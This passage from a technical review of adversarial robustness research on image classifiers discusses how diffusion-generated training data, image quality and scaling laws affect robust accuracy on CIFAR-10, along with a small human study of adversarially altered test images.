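The last figure was a record in 2024, and newer networks may have passed it. It applies only to CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy was much lower on harder datasets. Wang and colleagues' best network reached 42.67% on CIFAR-100 and 31.30% on Tiny-ImageNet. For Tiny-ImageNet, they used a generator trained on the full ImageNet collection, which contains many more real images. With a generator trained only on Tiny-ImageNet, robust accuracy was 23.40%.

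Diffusion models may be useful for more than generating images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that aligning a classifier's internal representations with a diffusion model's also consistently improved adversarial training.

### More images or fewer passes?

Wang and colleagues varied the number of generated images while keeping the length of training fixed. Over 400 epochs, the network trained on 14 million generated images, counting repeats. Dividing 14 million by the size of the generated set gives the average number of passes over each image:

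| Generated images | Passes over each | AutoAttack, best → last (%) | Overfitting gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.37 → 45.29 | 9.08 |
| 50,000 | 280 | 55.71 → 48.85 | 6.86 |
| 100,000 | 140 | 58.85 → 53.42 | 5.43 |
| 200,000 | 70 | 59.91 → 59.11 | 0.80 |
| 500,000 | 28 | 62.76 → 62.77 | −0.01 |
| 1 million | 14 | 63.35 → 63.50 | −0.15 |
| 5 million | 2.8 | 64.05 → 64.05 | 0.00 |
| 50 million | 0.3 | 64.53 → 64.51 | 0.02 |

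The gap nearly vanishes at 200,000 images, but the table can't show whether this is due to more images or fewer passes over each, because the length of training is fixed. The training length also partly explains why the results barely change in the bottom rows, since a network that trains on 14 million generated images can't use most of a set of 50 million.

In every row with generated images, the network saw each original CIFAR-10 image about 120 times, so repetition of the originals can't explain why the gap shrinks from one row to the next.

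In another series, Wang and colleagues kept the number of generated images at 20 million and trained for longer. Increasing training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised final accuracy under AutoAttack from 63.84% to 67.30%, still with no late decline. By the end of the longest run, the network had seen each original image, including the low-quality ones, about 480 times. Without generated images, robustness peaked after 86 passes and had fallen by 9.7 points by pass 400.

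Frequent repetition of low-quality images is therefore not enough to cause robust overfitting when they make up a small part of each batch. This doesn't refute the claim that the network overfits by memorizing such images, because the generated images may leave it less opportunity to memorize them. Accuracy on the training images fell as the generated set grew, which fits that explanation.

The number of different images still matters a little when each is used only a few times. In 1,600-epoch runs with the same batch size, robust accuracy was 66.34% with 5 million generated images (about 13 passes over each image on average) and 67.14% with 20 million (about 3 passes).

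### Cleaner images

To test the effect of image quality, Wang and colleagues varied the number of steps their diffusion model took to produce each image. The number of images stayed at one million, and so did the number of passes over each:

| Type of generator | Steps | FID | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional | 5 | 35.54 | 57.78 |
| Class-conditional | 10 | 2.48 | 62.81 |
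| Class-conditional | 20 | 1.82 | 63.35 |
| Unconditional, with pseudo-labels | 20 | 1.96 | 62.45 |

Better images clearly produced a more robust network. Even the poor images at the top of the table gave higher accuracy than training without generated images, which reached 54.37% at its best. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, since five repeated runs of the standard set-up had a standard deviation of 0.12 points.

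FID doesn't fully explain the differences in robust accuracy. The class-conditional images made in 10 steps have a worse FID than the unconditional ones made in 20, but training on them gave slightly higher robust accuracy. The labels may be the reason, because each class-conditional image is generated for a chosen class, while a classifier labels the unconditional images afterwards. Confirming this would take an experiment that changed only the labels.

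Wang and colleagues don't report the overfitting gap for these runs, so their results show that image quality affects robustness but not that it affects robust overfitting. The comparison of three generators is stronger evidence of an effect on overfitting, since only DDPM stopped the decline with the same number of images. However, Rebuffi and colleagues tuned the share of generated images for each generator, so the number of passes probably differed too.

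The experiments therefore separate the three effects only partly:

| Experiment | What varied | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Removing low-quality or random originals | Quality | Number of images and passes |
| Changing the size of the generated set | Number of images and passes over each | Generator and training length |
| Changing the number of diffusion steps | Quality | Number of images and passes |
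| Training for longer on 20 million images | Passes and weight updates | The images |
| Scaling laws, described below | Number of images and weight updates | About one pass over each image |

Quality is the easiest factor to isolate, and it matters in both original and generated data. But Maroto and Frossard's experiment suggests that removing hard images helps little once a large generated set is available. Treating hard images differently from the rest may still be worthwhile. Liu and colleagues report that using training data adaptively also improved robustness when they fine-tuned a pretrained network with additional data.

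### How far more data can go

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million generated images, showing each image about once. From the results they derived scaling laws, formulas that predict the loss from the size of the network and the training set. One of them is

L = A / N^0.24 + B / D^0.23 + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of images, and A is a constant. B and E depend on the FID. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data:

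E = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

Because the exponents are small, halving the part of the loss that comes from limited data takes about 20 times as many images, and halving the part that comes from limited network size takes about 18 times as many weights.

Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss, L, to robust accuracy with a linear formula, roughly 125.8% − 75.0% × L. With perfect images (an FID of zero), loss levels off at E = 0.48 and accuracy at about 90%. With images from their best generator (an FID of 1.65), E is 0.56 and the accuracy limit is about 84%. Better images would therefore raise the limit, while more images of the same quality would only bring the network closer to it.

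The best network they trained reached 74%, so this is a long extrapolation. Another of their formulas gives E = 0.52 for perfect images, which lowers the limit to about 87%. The formulas also predict accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, and that tends to be about one point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack.

The scaling laws did help with choosing a network. They implied that Wang and colleagues' best network was too large for its training budget. With the same budget, a network less than a third as large reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for theirs. Another network reached 71.7% after training once on each of 300 million generated images and on no real CIFAR-10 images, although the generators had learned from the real ones.

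They estimate that matching human accuracy by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. They conclude that progress will need better algorithms and network designs.

### Images that people also misclassify

Part of the remaining error may come from the test itself. AutoAttack fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team then tried to classify the altered versions and were right about 64% of the time on average. If they had classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would have been 90.46%.

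An altered image counted as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label. For example, a picture labelled "horse" had come to look like a dog. The rest mostly showed no clear object. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

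The human estimate of 90.46% is close to the 90% limit from the scaling law, but the agreement may be partly luck. The study had only three participants, all from the research team. The attack was designed to fool the network, so the estimate isn't human robust accuracy in the usual sense, and an attack designed to fool people might fool them more often. The participants also misclassified some of the unaltered images, so the attack didn't cause every mistake.

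The number of invalid images also depends on the network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work showing that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones. Attacks on a more robust network might therefore produce more than 727 invalid images, so evaluations can't all simply leave out the same 727.

Ambiguous test images make robust accuracy harder to interpret. If a perturbation within the allowed radius can turn a blurry horse into a convincing dog, "dog" is a sensible answer for the altered image, but the test counts it as an error. A network could therefore score higher by ignoring visible evidence. This matters a great deal when comparing networks with small differences in accuracy near the maximum, but little when they differ by ten points at around 50%.

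The study also found that some images altered within the usual radius of 8/255 no longer fit their labels, which provides some of the human evidence missing from the theory of implicit label noise. Bartoldson and colleagues show one case in which the weaker 10-step attack used in training turned a horse into something between a horse and a dog. But they didn't measure how common such images are in training, and attacks on a small ResNet-18 might produce far fewer.

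### Does more data make PGD more reliable?

None of these studies measured the overestimation gap, because they didn't report accuracy under PGD-10. Wang and colleagues used a 40-step PGD attack, but the difference between accuracy under that attack and under AutoAttack shows no consistent trend. In the runs with different amounts of data, the difference at the last checkpoint was 1.2 points without generated images and 0.7 with 50 million. In the runs with a larger batch size, the difference at the best checkpoint rose from 0.7 points without generated images to 1.0 with 20 million after 400 epochs.

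The runs that varied image quality are also inconclusive. Accuracy was 3.4 points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack with class-conditional images made in 10 steps, but only about 1.3 points higher with those made in 15 or 20. With images made in 5 steps, it was slightly lower under PGD. These irregular results may be due to chance or to misprints in the table.

Most of these differences are close to one point with or without generated images, so extra data has little room to reduce them. PGD-10 is a weaker attack and would probably show a larger gap. Running it on saved networks trained with different amounts of generated data would show whether extra data reduces that gap, and would take little compute.
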